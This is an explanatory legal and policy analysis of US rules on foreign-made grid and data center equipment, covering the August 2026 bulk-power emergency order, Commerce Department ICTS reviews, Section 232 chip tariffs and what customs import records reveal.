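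The government replies that dependence on foreign factories is a security risk. The determination cited a 2020 figure, reported by Martin, that US-headquartered companies supplied only 7 percent of the inverters shipped in the country. A foreign government could withhold equipment or parts, and more US production would reduce that danger. The August revision also suggests that officials were not simply protecting US manufacturers, because it dropped inverters that cannot connect to the grid, even though a ban on those could also have benefited US companies.

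This reply is a better argument for supporting US factories than for restricting allied ones. Korean and German suppliers already give buyers an alternative to China, and blocking their new models could worsen the shortage before US factories open. The government could reduce that harm by approving allied products quickly.

The departments' decisions on applications will show how much weight they give to security. The first router approvals, in April 2026, included products from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon, all US companies that could plausibly pass both a security review and a manufacturing test. An application from a Chinese-owned company would be more revealing if the company promised a large US factory but still controlled its inverters' updates from China.

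## The August 2026 emergency order on electric power equipment

Executive Order 14421, which President Trump signed on 26 August 2026, lets the Energy Secretary block equipment that the FCC has no authority over, such as a transformer with no electronics. A purchase becomes illegal only after the Secretary makes two findings about it. As of 6 December 2026, the Energy Department does not appear to have published any such findings or any rules. Orrick reads the order as placing no immediate obligations on private companies. Buyers still have to plan around it, because the Secretary can rule against a purchase that is already under way.

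### How a purchase becomes illegal

The order declares a national emergency over the foreign supply of equipment for the bulk-power system. Trump says such equipment might contain "digital backdoors" and that a trade disruption could cut off supply. He considers the threat greater than in his first term because data centers, artificial intelligence, advanced manufacturing and defense production have made the country more dependent on electricity. The order does not describe the data centers' own equipment as a threat.

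The Secretary can prohibit a transaction only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone acquires, imports, transfers or installs foreign-produced equipment of a kind that the order covers.
- A foreign country or citizen has an interest in the property, for example through the supply contract.
- The parties initiated the transaction after 26 August 2026.
- The Secretary finds that a person tied to a Covered Foreign Entity designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment, or a critical component, software or service associated with it.
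- The Secretary finds that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorized access, malicious remote action or supply disruption affecting the bulk-power system, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or public safety.

The last condition is broad enough to cover almost any serious concern. The main check on the Secretary is a procedural requirement to coordinate with the White House budget office and consult the Departments of War, Commerce and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence.

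Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, advises that the department may rule on individual transactions before it publishes general rules. Another firm, Pillsbury, agrees but expects a staff shortage to make the department use all the time it has.

Ben Boucher, a supply chain analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told the energy news site Latitude Media that China would account for 99.9 percent of the affected import value.

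### Equipment, software and services

The equipment list includes substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, protective relays, turbines, meters and industrial control systems. It also names grid-connected inverters, battery storage systems, and UPS systems "supporting critical infrastructure," none of which a similar order in 2020 named. The 2020 list covered large and backup generators, and the new one adds small generators.

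The generator entries matter to campuses that build their own power plants, including those buying gas turbine generators from China's Yantai Jereh. Turbines are on the list, but the order covers generation "needed to maintain electric system reliability." The owner of a plant that serves one campus and has no grid connection could argue that the plant doesn't affect the reliability of anyone else's power.

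Firmware, maintenance and remote access can also bring equipment under the order, but lawyers differ on whether it covers contracts that involve no equipment. The order prohibits acquiring, importing, transferring or installing equipment. The Secretary's first finding includes software and services, so he could block a German inverter because a Chinese company runs its monitoring platform. Read literally, though, the order does not prohibit a contract for updates alone, because no equipment changes hands. Stoel Rives, however, advises that service agreements and firmware update channels are in scope.

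### Exemptions and penalties

A buyer may be able to go ahead despite adverse findings, because the Secretary can issue a license or approve a deal if the parties agree to reduce the risk. For a foreign-made battery system, they might agree that a US company will take over the firmware updates and shut off the Chinese supplier's access. The Secretary can also publish a list of prequalified vendors and equipment that are exempt from the main prohibition, but can still restrict them later. Davis Wright Tremaine expects these procedures may matter as much to new projects as the prohibition itself.

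The penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US economic sanctions. The maximum civil fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations are crimes. If the Secretary prohibited a purchase the size of Sanxing's $132 million transformer contract and the buyer completed it anyway, the fine could reach $264 million. A buyer who restructures a deal to evade the order could face the same penalties.

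### Contracts older than the order

The order does not define "initiated." A large purchase usually involves a letter of intent, a purchase order, a notice to proceed and a series of payments, and Stoel Rives notes that any of these might initiate the transaction. Another clause applies the prohibitions "notwithstanding any contract entered into" before the order's date.

Suppose the Texas operator ordered its transformer in March 2025 and the unit reaches Houston in September 2027. If the whole purchase is a single transaction, it began before the order, and the order would not apply to it. But the order lists acquisition, importation, transfer and installation as separate actions, so the import and the installation might each count as a transaction initiated in 2027. Pillsbury warns buyers not to assume that a signed purchase order protects a later import or installation.

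The clause on older contracts supports Pillsbury's caution, because it would have little effect if the contract date settled the matter. Even then, it would keep an older agreement from shielding new orders, such as those a utility places each year under a ten-year supply agreement signed in 2024.

The answer will affect deliveries for years, because a transformer bought just before the order would arrive in early 2029 if it took the average two and a half years. The Sanxing contract has less protection under any interpretation, since the company announced it on 24 September 2026, four weeks after the order.

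### Equipment already in place

The Secretary can impose conditions on equipment that predates the order, ranging from an inventory to removal. He must first make the same two findings. Before ordering an owner to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove anything, he must also consider reliability, safety, continuity of service and whether secure replacements are available. Stoel Rives points out that he must weigh these factors but that they do not limit his power. The firm considers forced replacement unlikely but costly enough that owners should plan for it.

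Boucher expects removal orders only for particular high-risk suppliers, because a blanket order against Chinese batteries would cover about 95 percent of US storage systems. An owner ordered to remove equipment might have to bear the cost. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) notes that the emergency order contains no provisions on indemnification or on relief from federally controlled project deadlines.

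Equipment that an owner buys and installs after 26 August 2026, but before the Secretary makes any finding, fits neither provision well. The power over installed equipment doesn't cover equipment installed after that date, and the main prohibition seems to apply only to transactions that can still be stopped. The Secretary could instead use a third clause to order the replacement of equipment that poses "an unacceptable risk to national security." Foley & Lardner observes that this clause is not expressly limited to grid equipment or to Covered Foreign Entities. Read in isolation, it could extend even to servers, but it grants only the powers necessary to implement an order about the bulk-power system, so it would be a weak basis for removing a server.

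### The UPS behind the data center's meter

The order is least clear about the test UPS, which is in a server hall "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility's electricity meter. Three parts of the text are relevant to it, and they support different conclusions.

First, the definition of the bulk-power system includes transmission lines of 69 kilovolts or more and excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy." The server hall's supply is far below 69 kilovolts, but Davis Wright Tremaine cautions that the threshold may apply only to lines and is not a complete test for other equipment. The 69-kilovolt threshold is lower than the 100 kilovolts at which the grid's mandatory reliability standards generally begin, so a project outside those standards can still fall under the order.

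The distribution exclusion is also an awkward fit. Local distribution usually means a utility's lower-voltage network for homes and businesses, but the Texas campus takes power directly from a 345-kilovolt line and carries it to its buildings on private cables. The exclusion would more plausibly cover an identical UPS in a smaller data center on an ordinary utility feeder.

Second, the equipment list begins with "items used in bulk-power system substations, control rooms, or power generating stations" and then gives examples. A server hall is not one of these places. If the opening words limit the examples, the order covers a UPS that protects the control computers in a substation but not one that protects AI servers. On first reading, Boucher similarly understood the order to extend no further than the substation transformer.

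Third, the list covers UPS systems "supporting critical infrastructure." That phrase would add little if it referred only to substations and power plants, which are already critical infrastructure. Federal policy also treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so the phrase could include large AI data centers. Stoel Rives argues that the text alone can't settle the question, because the distribution exclusion describes the network while the equipment definition explicitly names UPS systems.

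The closing sentence of the new order's definition helps the operator because it excludes items that are not on the list *or* have broader uses unrelated to the order's security concerns. The 2020 order excluded items only if they were not on its list and also had broader uses beyond the grid. Hospitals, banks and offices all use UPS systems, so the operator could argue that these systems are exempt for their broader uses even if they are listed.

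Pillsbury considers the order more likely to cover equipment that connects at transmission voltage, provides services to the grid or supports critical infrastructure. It advises that the meter's location does not determine coverage. The Texas campus connects at transmission voltage and may support critical infrastructure.

Even a UPS that never sends power to the grid can also disturb it, because the UPS controls when a data center stops drawing grid power. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led data centers to move about 1,500 megawatts of demand to backup power almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards. Those systems were protecting the servers as their owners intended, but a supplier with remote control of the settings at many sites could cause a similar drop on purpose.

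The narrow reading fits the definition's grammar better, and the operator of the test UPS has another defense because the unit's only Chinese parts are bare cells. The Secretary would have to call those cells a critical component and then find that they put the bulk-power system at undue risk, probably by citing the danger of a supply disruption. If the department adopted the broad reading, it could much more easily target a UPS with Chinese firmware and a remote connection.

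### The transformer, the servers and the battery container

The order applies most clearly to the large transformer, because that is a Chinese-made substation transformer connected to the transmission network. If the local utility owns the substation, the order would apply to the utility's purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore urges developers to establish who selects the equipment and who pays if it has to be changed.

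Even so, the department might leave this transformer out of its first rules. In July 2020 it signaled that it would start with transformers whose lower-voltage side was 69 kilovolts or more, according to Stoel Rives. The test transformer's lower-voltage side is 34.5 kilovolts. Such a threshold covers transformers that link parts of the transmission network but excludes many that serve a single large customer. If the department used it again, data centers could keep buying Chinese transformers for their own substations.

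The risk finding would also be harder to justify for a transformer with no Chinese electronics. The Secretary could cite supply disruption instead of remote access, but blocking the sale would cause the shortage that the order is supposed to prevent. Supply disruption is a more persuasive reason for a rule that gradually moves the whole market away from Chinese factories than for rejecting one finished unit.

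The servers are outside the order because neither servers nor optical transceivers are on the equipment list.

The battery container probably falls outside the main prohibition because a US company assembles it. If the inverter in the next cabinet came from China, the prohibition would cover it, because the order names grid-connected inverters. A container built in a Korean factory with Chinese cells would raise the same questions as the UPS, but the case for coverage could be stronger. The operator may have promised the utility to limit its peak demand, and Pillsbury counts services to the grid as a reason for coverage.

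### The 2020 order and what became of it

Trump declared a similar emergency on 1 May 2020 in Executive Order 13920. Morgan Lewis (2020) described it at the time as a move to ban the unrestricted import or use of grid equipment from foreign adversaries. The 2026 order reuses much of its structure, with these main changes:

| | Executive Order 13920 (2020) | Executive Order 14421 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
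| Foreign target | Foreign adversaries, which the department took to be six governments | Covered Foreign Entities, a larger group |
| Newly named equipment | None | Inverters, battery storage, some UPS systems, small generators |
| Equipment assembled in the United States | Not exempt | Outside the main prohibition |
| Equipment already installed | Recommendations only | Conditions up to removal |
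| Evasion | No separate clause | Prohibited |
| Deadline for rules | 150 days | 120 days, "as needed" |

The department missed its 150-day deadline in 2020. According to POWER, an official confirmed on 5 October, a week after the deadline, that a proposed rule would come later in the fall. The department never completed one.

The Department of Energy issued only one prohibition order, on 17 December 2020. The order applied to utilities that owned or operated the electric infrastructure serving designated Critical Defense Facilities, and only if the department notified them. It barred those utilities from certain equipment made or supplied by companies under Chinese jurisdiction. It would not have imposed any obligations on a private data center.

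The prohibition took effect on 16 January 2021. Four days later President Biden suspended the executive order it was based on, and his administration began a broader review of supply chains. The department revoked the prohibition effective 20 April 2021, and the emergency expired on 1 May.

Stoel Rives considers this history the best available guide to how fast the department will move, but warns clients not to count on a repeat. The administration that issued the 2020 order left office within nine months, whereas the current one has more than two years left. The new order also cites data centers and AI, which gives officials less reason to confine it to military sites. Utilities have had six years of warning, and Boucher told Latitude Media that they have been very hesitant to use Chinese equipment for this reason, which should soften the effect on them. Data center developers have less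 of that experience, and he links the recent rise in Chinese transformer imports to their demand.

### Emergency powers and the Supreme Court

IEEPA lets the President act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad once he has declared a national emergency. Among other things, he may regulate or prohibit the acquisition, use, transfer or importation of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The order's main prohibition follows this wording closely, which is why it covers only transactions that involve a foreign interest.

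In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the same law, IEEPA, does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation. The majority held that this word does not include a power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

That ruling leaves import bans largely unaffected, because the statute expressly allows the President to prohibit importation. Justice Kavanaugh objected in his dissent that, on the majority's view, a President could block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on any of them. The ruling would matter if the Energy Department tried to use the order to raise money. A large fee for each license to import a Chinese transformer would closely resemble a tariff, and an importer could challenge it on that basis.

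A challenger might also cite the reasoning of three of the six justices in the majority that Congress must speak clearly when it gives the President a power of great economic importance. A ban on most of the country's battery supply would certainly meet that description. But this argument is unlikely to succeed against a ban on imports, because the word "prohibit" is about as clear as a statute can be.

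The power over installed equipment is more vulnerable to legal challenge. IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and a US company that has paid in full for a Chinese transformer may own it outright. The government would then need to show a remaining foreign interest, such as a warranty, a service contract or a software license. Courts have let the government define such interests broadly in sanctions cases. If the battery container were already installed, the supplier's continuing role in its firmware would probably be enough, but the government would have a much harder case for a transformer that nobody in China maintains.

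An owner could also demand to see the evidence. A federal appeals court held in 2014, in the Ralls wind farm case, that the government had to give the company the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. That case arose under the investment review law, but the owner of a battery system facing removal could make the same constitutional argument.

The emergency will end on 26 August 2027 unless Trump publishes a notice in the 90 days before that date to continue it. Congress can end it sooner by passing a resolution, which Trump can veto.

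### What happens next

The Department of Energy took public comments from 9 September to 9 October and held a public webinar about its questions during that period. Its *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) presented the webinar as part of giving companies "a predictable path forward."

The implementing rules are due by 24 December 2026. No draft appears to be public, so a final rule by that date would have to skip the usual public comment period. Agencies often skip it for emergency-powers rules, arguing that the rules concern foreign affairs. The department could also publish a partial rule, or none, because the order requires rules only "as needed." The Secretary would keep the power to rule on individual purchases even if the department missed the deadline.

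By 22 February 2027, the Secretary must also recommend changes to federal purchasing rules to account for security risks in energy infrastructure and favor US-made equipment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The council that writes those rules then has 90 days to consider proposing amendments, so a draft could appear by late May. The amendments would govern what federal agencies buy and would not directly restrict a private campus.

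## Commerce Department reviews of technology transactions and imports

The August 2026 grid order takes much of its wording from Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019. The earlier order lets the Commerce Secretary block or set conditions on deals in information and communications technology and services (ICTS) linked to a foreign adversary. This power can cover servers and optical transceivers, which the grid order leaves out, and firmware updates to equipment assembled in the United States. Commerce has publicly used it to ban one company's products and to write one rule for a class of goods, connected cars. The department also investigates imports under Section 232, which lets the President tax or limit them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls, handles both the ICTS reviews and the import investigations.

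### What Commerce can review

The review rules, in part 791 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, define ICTS as hardware, software or services whose main purpose is to process, store, retrieve or communicate data electronically. A transaction includes buying, importing, transferring, installing or using this technology. The final rules, published in the Federal Register as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), also count continuing activities such as software updates and repairs as transactions. Importing includes electronic transmission, so a Chinese supplier that sends firmware over the internet to a battery in Texas is importing technology into the United States.

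The rules apply to transactions since 19 January 2021. Commerce treats each new delivery or update as a separate transaction, even under an older contract. Because use counts as a transaction, the department could act against equipment already running in a data center.

A foreign country or citizen must have some interest in the deal, however slight. Commerce must also establish that:

- the technology is integral to one of several broad fields, which include communications networks, critical infrastructure, artificial intelligence and clean energy storage;
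- its designer, developer, maker or supplier is under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, direction or jurisdiction; and
- the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

The link to an adversary is easy to establish for most Chinese suppliers. A company has this link if it is headquartered in China or if Chinese owners can direct its important decisions, for instance through a "dominant minority" of the votes. Commerce also treats a company as a supplier if it operates, maintains, repairs or updates the technology, which covers the Chinese firm responsible for the test battery container's firmware. The grid order's main prohibition probably exempts this container because a US company assembled it, but part 791 has no exemption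 for US assembly or for a Chinese-owned factory in Texas.

In judging the risk, the department can consider the technology's capabilities and market share, the supplier's conduct, the severity and likelihood of harm, and whether safeguards would work. It does not have to show that anyone has misused the equipment.

### Reviewing one supplier: Kaspersky

A case normally goes through these steps:

1. Commerce opens a review on its own initiative or after a referral from another agency. It can demand documents and sworn answers.
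2. If it concludes that the transaction meets the conditions, it gives other agencies 21 days to comment.
3. It gives those agencies another 21 days' notice, then serves an Initial Determination that proposes a ban or conditions.
4. The parties have 30 days to dispute the findings or offer safeguards. Commerce can extend this by up to 30 days.
5. Commerce seeks the other agencies' agreement and issues a Final Determination, normally within 180 days of serving the initial one. It must publish any ban.

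In its reviews through December 2024, the Commerce Department looked at everything a supplier provided rather than at single sales. Companies do not have to report purchases in advance and cannot get advance clearance, although Commerce has considered a licensing process that would provide it. The department's 2026 regulatory agenda lists that process as a long-term project with no action expected within 12 months, according to *tariffs trade remedies export controls among rules on doc docket*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

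Commerce announced its first ban, on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, on 20 June 2024, more than three years after issuing the interim rules. Antivirus programs can read and change almost anything on a computer, and they receive constant updates. Commerce found that Russia could exploit this access to collect data, install malware or withhold updates. Kaspersky offered to let outsiders check its products, but the department decided this would not remove the risk. The ban on new sales began on 20 July, and the ban on updates on 29 September.

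Customers who kept the software faced no penalty. But that September, Kaspersky used its update channel to remove its program from many US computers and install another company's antivirus, which surprised some owners. The replacement was apparently harmless, but it showed how much control an update channel can give a supplier over its customers' computers.

A similar ban on the battery container's Chinese supplier could end the supplier's access to containers across the country, but it would also stop the supplier from providing security patches. Commerce could instead let the supplier keep writing updates on condition that a US company tests them and controls their release.

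### Regulating a whole class: connected vehicles

Commerce can also regulate a class of transactions without reviewing each supplier. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows only one such rule in part 791, which covers connected vehicles. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments in March 2024, proposed the rule that September and completed it in January 2025 as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*.

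The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule covers the systems that connect a passenger car to outside networks and the software that drives it automatically. It bars software with a sufficient link to China or Russia starting with model year 2027, and connection hardware with such a link starting with model year 2030. Importers and carmakers must declare that they comply, and they can apply for permission to make an otherwise prohibited sale. A Chinese-controlled carmaker cannot sell new connected cars in the United States even if it builds them there.

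A rule for data centers could follow the same pattern. Commerce could ban Chinese network hardware after a set date, require server suppliers to certify that their machines contain none, and grant exceptions where buyers have no alternative. Such a rule could cover a transceiver inside a server from Mexico as well as one an operator buys separately. An FCC listing might not, because the commission's component rule applies only to named companies.

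But the vehicle rule would be a poor model for the battery container. BIS asked about battery management systems in March 2024 and then left them out of its proposal. The final rule also exempts firmware, which is software written for a particular device, mainly to control it. If officials copied that exemption into a data center rule, the Chinese supplier could keep updating the battery's firmware.

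### The shelved data center rule

Commerce has been working on a data center rule since at least late 2024, when the Biden administration said it intended to regulate foreign-adversary products for cloud computing and data centers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *exports trade remedy proceedings among rules on doc docket* lists an early version as a proposed rule. By spring 2025 the department planned to issue an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) gives its title as "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers." That title suggests the rule would cover switches and transceivers and have little effect on transformers or batteries. Commerce does not appear to have published a draft.

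In February 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had shelved restrictions on sales of Chinese data center equipment ahead of Trump's meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping, then planned for April. According to the story, which The Standard ran as *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*, officials also paused measures on Chinese phone companies, TP-Link routers, and electric trucks and buses. One source said Commerce could revive some of the measures if relations worsened after the meeting.

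The Commerce Department's 2026 agenda still includes an interim final rule on data centers, but lists it as a long-term action, and the department has announced no date for it. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* does not mention the rule among BIS's three most important actions for fiscal 2026.

The FCC is now handling part of this subject. In August, officials hoped to publish the FCC's draft ban on new Chinese transceivers during 2026, according to China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026). Commerce could help complete the ban, because an ICTS finding is one of the security determinations that allow the FCC to add equipment to its Covered List.

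### Why Commerce has used the power so little

Trade diplomacy is the best-documented reason for the pause. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in October 2025, under which China delayed new restrictions on rare-earth exports. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that leaders of the Commerce office responsible for ICTS then instructed staff to "focus on Iran and Russia." Commerce said it was actively using its authority to address foreign technology risks. But the later agenda put the rules on data centers, routers and large vehicles in the long-term category, which is consistent with the sources' account.

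Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, considered the pause predictable because China had made clear that it expected no new technology restrictions. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, objected that the United States was trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths while giving it new leverage over data centers. China has also repeatedly extended its pauses on mineral export restrictions for only short periods, now until January 2027, which gives Washington a continuing reason to hold back.

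Diplomacy explains only part of the delay. According to two of Reuters' sources, Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler had been slow to advance the measures for much of 2025, saying he needed support from the White House and the Commerce Secretary. The truce came only that October. In 2026, after the truce, the administration let the FCC restrict routers and inverters, both of which Chinese companies sell in large numbers.

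Morgan Lewis sees a shift from Commerce's ICTS authority to the FCC's Covered List, since the FCC has now acted on drones and routers that Commerce had been preparing to regulate. The Covered List may be diplomatically easier to use because an FCC category can cover goods from every foreign country, while an ICTS restriction requires a link to a foreign adversary. The FCC's draft on transceivers fits this explanation less well because it specifically covers Chinese ones.

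The office, which Commerce formally created only in March 2022, has also lost experienced people. Commerce removed its head in January 2026. Many of BIS's career leaders and senior staff have also left, according to Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026). The article reports that the ICTS office had imposed no new restrictions since Trump returned to office. Lawyers who work with the office have speculated that its careful method was too slow for the administration. The FCC has instead listed broad categories and left companies to seek exceptions afterward.

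Reviewing transceiver suppliers one at a time would be slow even with a full staff. A ban on InnoLight would leave Eoptolink and other Chinese makers free to take its customers. A class rule could cover them all, but officials would have to decide which modules to include, how buyers can trace their parts, and how long other factories need to replace the supply. Officials took about ten months to write the rule for cars, when they had a functioning office and political support.

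Congress may press Commerce to act. In August 2026 a House committee on competition with China concluded that FCC rules alone could not stop the threats it had identified from Chinese telecommunications companies. Law360 suggests that lawsuits against the FCC could also return the lead to Commerce, whose authority was designed for this kind of problem.

### Section 232 investigations

Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the Commerce Department investigates whether a product is entering the country "in such quantities or under such circumstances" that it threatens to impair national security. Commerce can start an investigation itself or at the request of another agency or an interested company. It must consult the Defense Department and report to the President within 270 days.

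If Commerce finds a threat, the President has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do, and then 15 days to carry out his decision. He can impose tariffs or quotas, require import licenses, or negotiate with other countries. If negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, he can take other measures.

Under Section 232, the threat doesn't have to come from an adversary. Officials must consider whether US industry can meet defense needs and how foreign competition affects the economy. Heavy dependence on South Korean transformers could therefore justify a tariff, but not an ICTS ban.

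### The January 2026 semiconductor tariff

In the semiconductor investigation, for example, Commerce sent its report to the President on 22 December 2025, within the 270-day limit. The report found that the United States fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

On 14 January 2026 Trump issued Proclamation 11002, which imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them from the next day. The tariff applies to goods under three tariff codes for computers, computer units and parts, Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) reports, and only if the chips meet technical thresholds. As issued, the proclamation set two narrow ranges:

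- total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200; or
- total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second, which includes AMD's MI325X.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors are too fast for either range. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the tariff as falling on chips not intended for use in the United States. Around the same time, Commerce eased its policy on exporting some advanced chips to China. The tariff would apply to an H200 that a Taiwanese factory ships to China through the United States. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation forbids this for this tariff.

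Importers pay no tariff under the proclamation on covered chips, or on products containing them, that are for use in US data centers. The proclamation also exempts repairs and replacements, research, startups, the US public sector, and consumer and civil industrial uses outside data centers. The Commerce Secretary can exempt further uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the proclamation does not explain how its general exemption for supporting that supply chain will work.

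The data center exemption does not depend on where the server was assembled or who made its other parts, so a Chinese transceiver would not disqualify the server. Importers must claim the exemption by end use, so their claims could also help officials identify shipments meant for data centers.

Further Section 232 measures could affect other equipment. The semiconductor proclamation and another issued the same day on critical minerals both left open the possibility of wider tariffs, according to Perkins Coie's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026). The minerals investigation also covered products made from those minerals, including batteries, but Trump chose to negotiate with other countries first.

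Existing tariffs on steel, aluminum and copper can apply to finished goods that contain those metals. Commerce's agenda includes two rules for adding more such goods, one for steel and aluminum and one for copper, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists both as long-term actions. These tariffs matter most for transformers, which contain large amounts of steel and copper.

A tariff raises the price of imported equipment but does not establish whether the equipment is safe. If a 25 percent tariff applied to the full value of Sanxing's $132 million transformer contract, the importer would owe $33 million. Customs officers would check the declared value, origin and tariff code, but they would not test the monitors or look for a remote connection. Over time, the higher price could encourage US production and reduce the risk of a supply cutoff, but it would not prevent sabotage through equipment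 that buyers still import and install. The President could perhaps require a security check through an import license, but the January tariff contains no such requirement.

### The four purchases

| Item | What an ICTS restriction could cover | Effect of Section 232 |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | Chinese-made monitors and controls, but not the core and coils | Metal tariffs can raise its price |
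| UPS | Probably nothing if the only Chinese parts are bare cells | A future battery tariff could raise its price |
| Servers | The Chinese transceivers inside them | The January chip tariff exempts use in US data centers |
| Battery container | The management system, its firmware and its updates | A tariff can apply to the imported cells |

The transformer's main purpose is to change voltage, so most of it falls outside the definition of ICTS. Even if the transformer is connected to critical infrastructure, Commerce must still identify some information technology in the transaction. A Chinese monitoring device that reports over a network would probably qualify, and the department could require the buyer to replace it. If a US company made all the electronics, Commerce would have little to review, even if the rest of the transformer came from China.

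The UPS would be a stronger candidate for review if its Chinese cells came in modules with their own electronics, because those electronics process and communicate data about the cells.

The servers clearly count as information technology. Their Taiwanese assembler isn't linked to a foreign adversary for this purpose, but the makers of their transceivers are, and Commerce could ban those modules wherever a factory installs them. The risk finding would be harder to support because no public evidence shows that a Chinese transceiver has given anyone access to data. Officials could point to China's large market share and the damage a supply cutoff would do to critical infrastructure, but they would then have to explain why a sudden ban would not cause similar damage.

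The battery container fits Commerce's authority best, though its supplier could argue that the management system's main purpose is to control a battery rather than to handle data. Commerce would probably reply that the system controls the battery by collecting data from the cells, processing it and sending commands. The department named energy generation and storage as a priority for ICTS regulation in 2024. It could ban the Chinese supplier's updates, or allow them under a US company's supervision, without making the operator replace the cells. A tariff would raise the cost of importing the cells but would not apply to firmware updates delivered over the internet.

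## What customs records show and miss about data center imports

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) collects data on commercial imports, including the manufacturer, the country of origin, the price and the buyer. Its forms have no general field for the goods' intended use. Officials can count the large transformers that arrive from China in a month, but they cannot tell from these records how many went to data centers.

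Most tariffs depend only on the type of goods and their origin, so customs officers can usually collect them without knowing how the goods will be used. The newer security rules also depend on facts such as who writes a device's firmware or who can access it remotely, and standard customs forms have no fields for these.

### The stages of an import

Suppose the large transformer travels by ship from Shanghai to Houston. The import goes through these stages:

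1. Advance cargo data. The importer sends CBP a security filing with the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer or supplier, the country of origin, the first six digits of the tariff code and the first delivery address. For containers, this is due 24 hours before loading. Heavy loose cargo, such as a transformer, can have a later deadline.
2. Manifest. The shipping company sends CBP a list of the ship's cargo, with a description, weight, sender and recipient for each shipment.
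3. Entry. The importer of record, usually through a customs broker, asks CBP to release the goods. It has 15 days from their arrival.
4. Release. CBP lets the goods leave the port, often without a physical inspection.
5. Entry summary. Within 10 working days, the importer files the full ten-digit tariff code, the value, the quantity and the duty owed.
6. Final assessment and audit. CBP normally settles the duty about ten months after entry. The importer must keep its records for five years, and CBP can demand them during that time.

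The importer can move the transformer to the campus before CBP has the entry summary, so officials who wanted to stop a banned unit at the port might have to rely on the earlier, less detailed filings.

The delivery address in the security filing is the closest available record of the site. For the test transformer, it may well be the campus, because moving such a heavy unit twice is expensive. For a UPS, it is more likely to be a distributor's warehouse. US trade law allows CBP to use the advance data to look for dangerous or smuggled cargo and to choose shipments for closer attention, but not to enforce commercial rules such as duties.

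The test servers cross the Mexican border by truck, so they need no importer security filing. The trucking company can send its cargo data as little as an hour before arrival, or half an hour if it belongs to a trusted-trader program. The entry summary later gives a state of destination, so CBP can usually tell that the servers are going to Texas. If a shipment is going to several states, the importer reports the state that receives the most by value.

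### Who can see the data

| Field | What the importer files | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff code | A ten-digit number for the type of goods | Monthly totals |
| Origin | Usually the country of last substantial transformation | Monthly totals |
| Value | Normally the price paid | Monthly totals |
| Quantity | Number of units or another measure | Monthly totals, plus packages and weight for each sea shipment |
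| Maker | A code for the manufacturer or shipper | The shipper's name on sea shipments, unless the importer has it withheld |
| Importer of record | A tax number or a number from CBP | Not published |
| Consignee | The US buyer or recipient | The consignee's name on sea shipments, unless it has it withheld |

CBP can see every field in its electronic system, and more than 40 other federal agencies can use parts of it, generally for the imports they regulate. The FCC used to require a separate declaration, Form 740, for imported devices that emit radio energy, but it abolished the form in 2017. An ordinary customs entry for an inverter does not have to show whether the FCC has authorized the model.

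The Census Bureau compiles trade statistics from the entry summaries. It publishes monthly totals by tariff code, country and customs district, but the law forbids it from revealing an individual company's trade.

The consignee field is of limited help in finding data centers because CBP generally defines the consignee as the US party to which the foreign seller sold the goods. If a distributor buys the test UPS and resells it, the distributor is the consignee, even if a truck takes the UPS straight from the port to the data center.

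### Why sea cargo is easier to trace

Anyone can buy some of the data from ship manifests, which Congress made public in 1984, according to the Second Circuit's *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020). The eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lists the 22 data fields that Customs and Border Protection sells. They include the names and addresses of the shipper and consignee, the ports, the weight and a description of the goods, but not their value, country of origin or tariff code. Companies such as Panjiva, Datamyne and Import Genius frequently use this data, according to International Trade Today.

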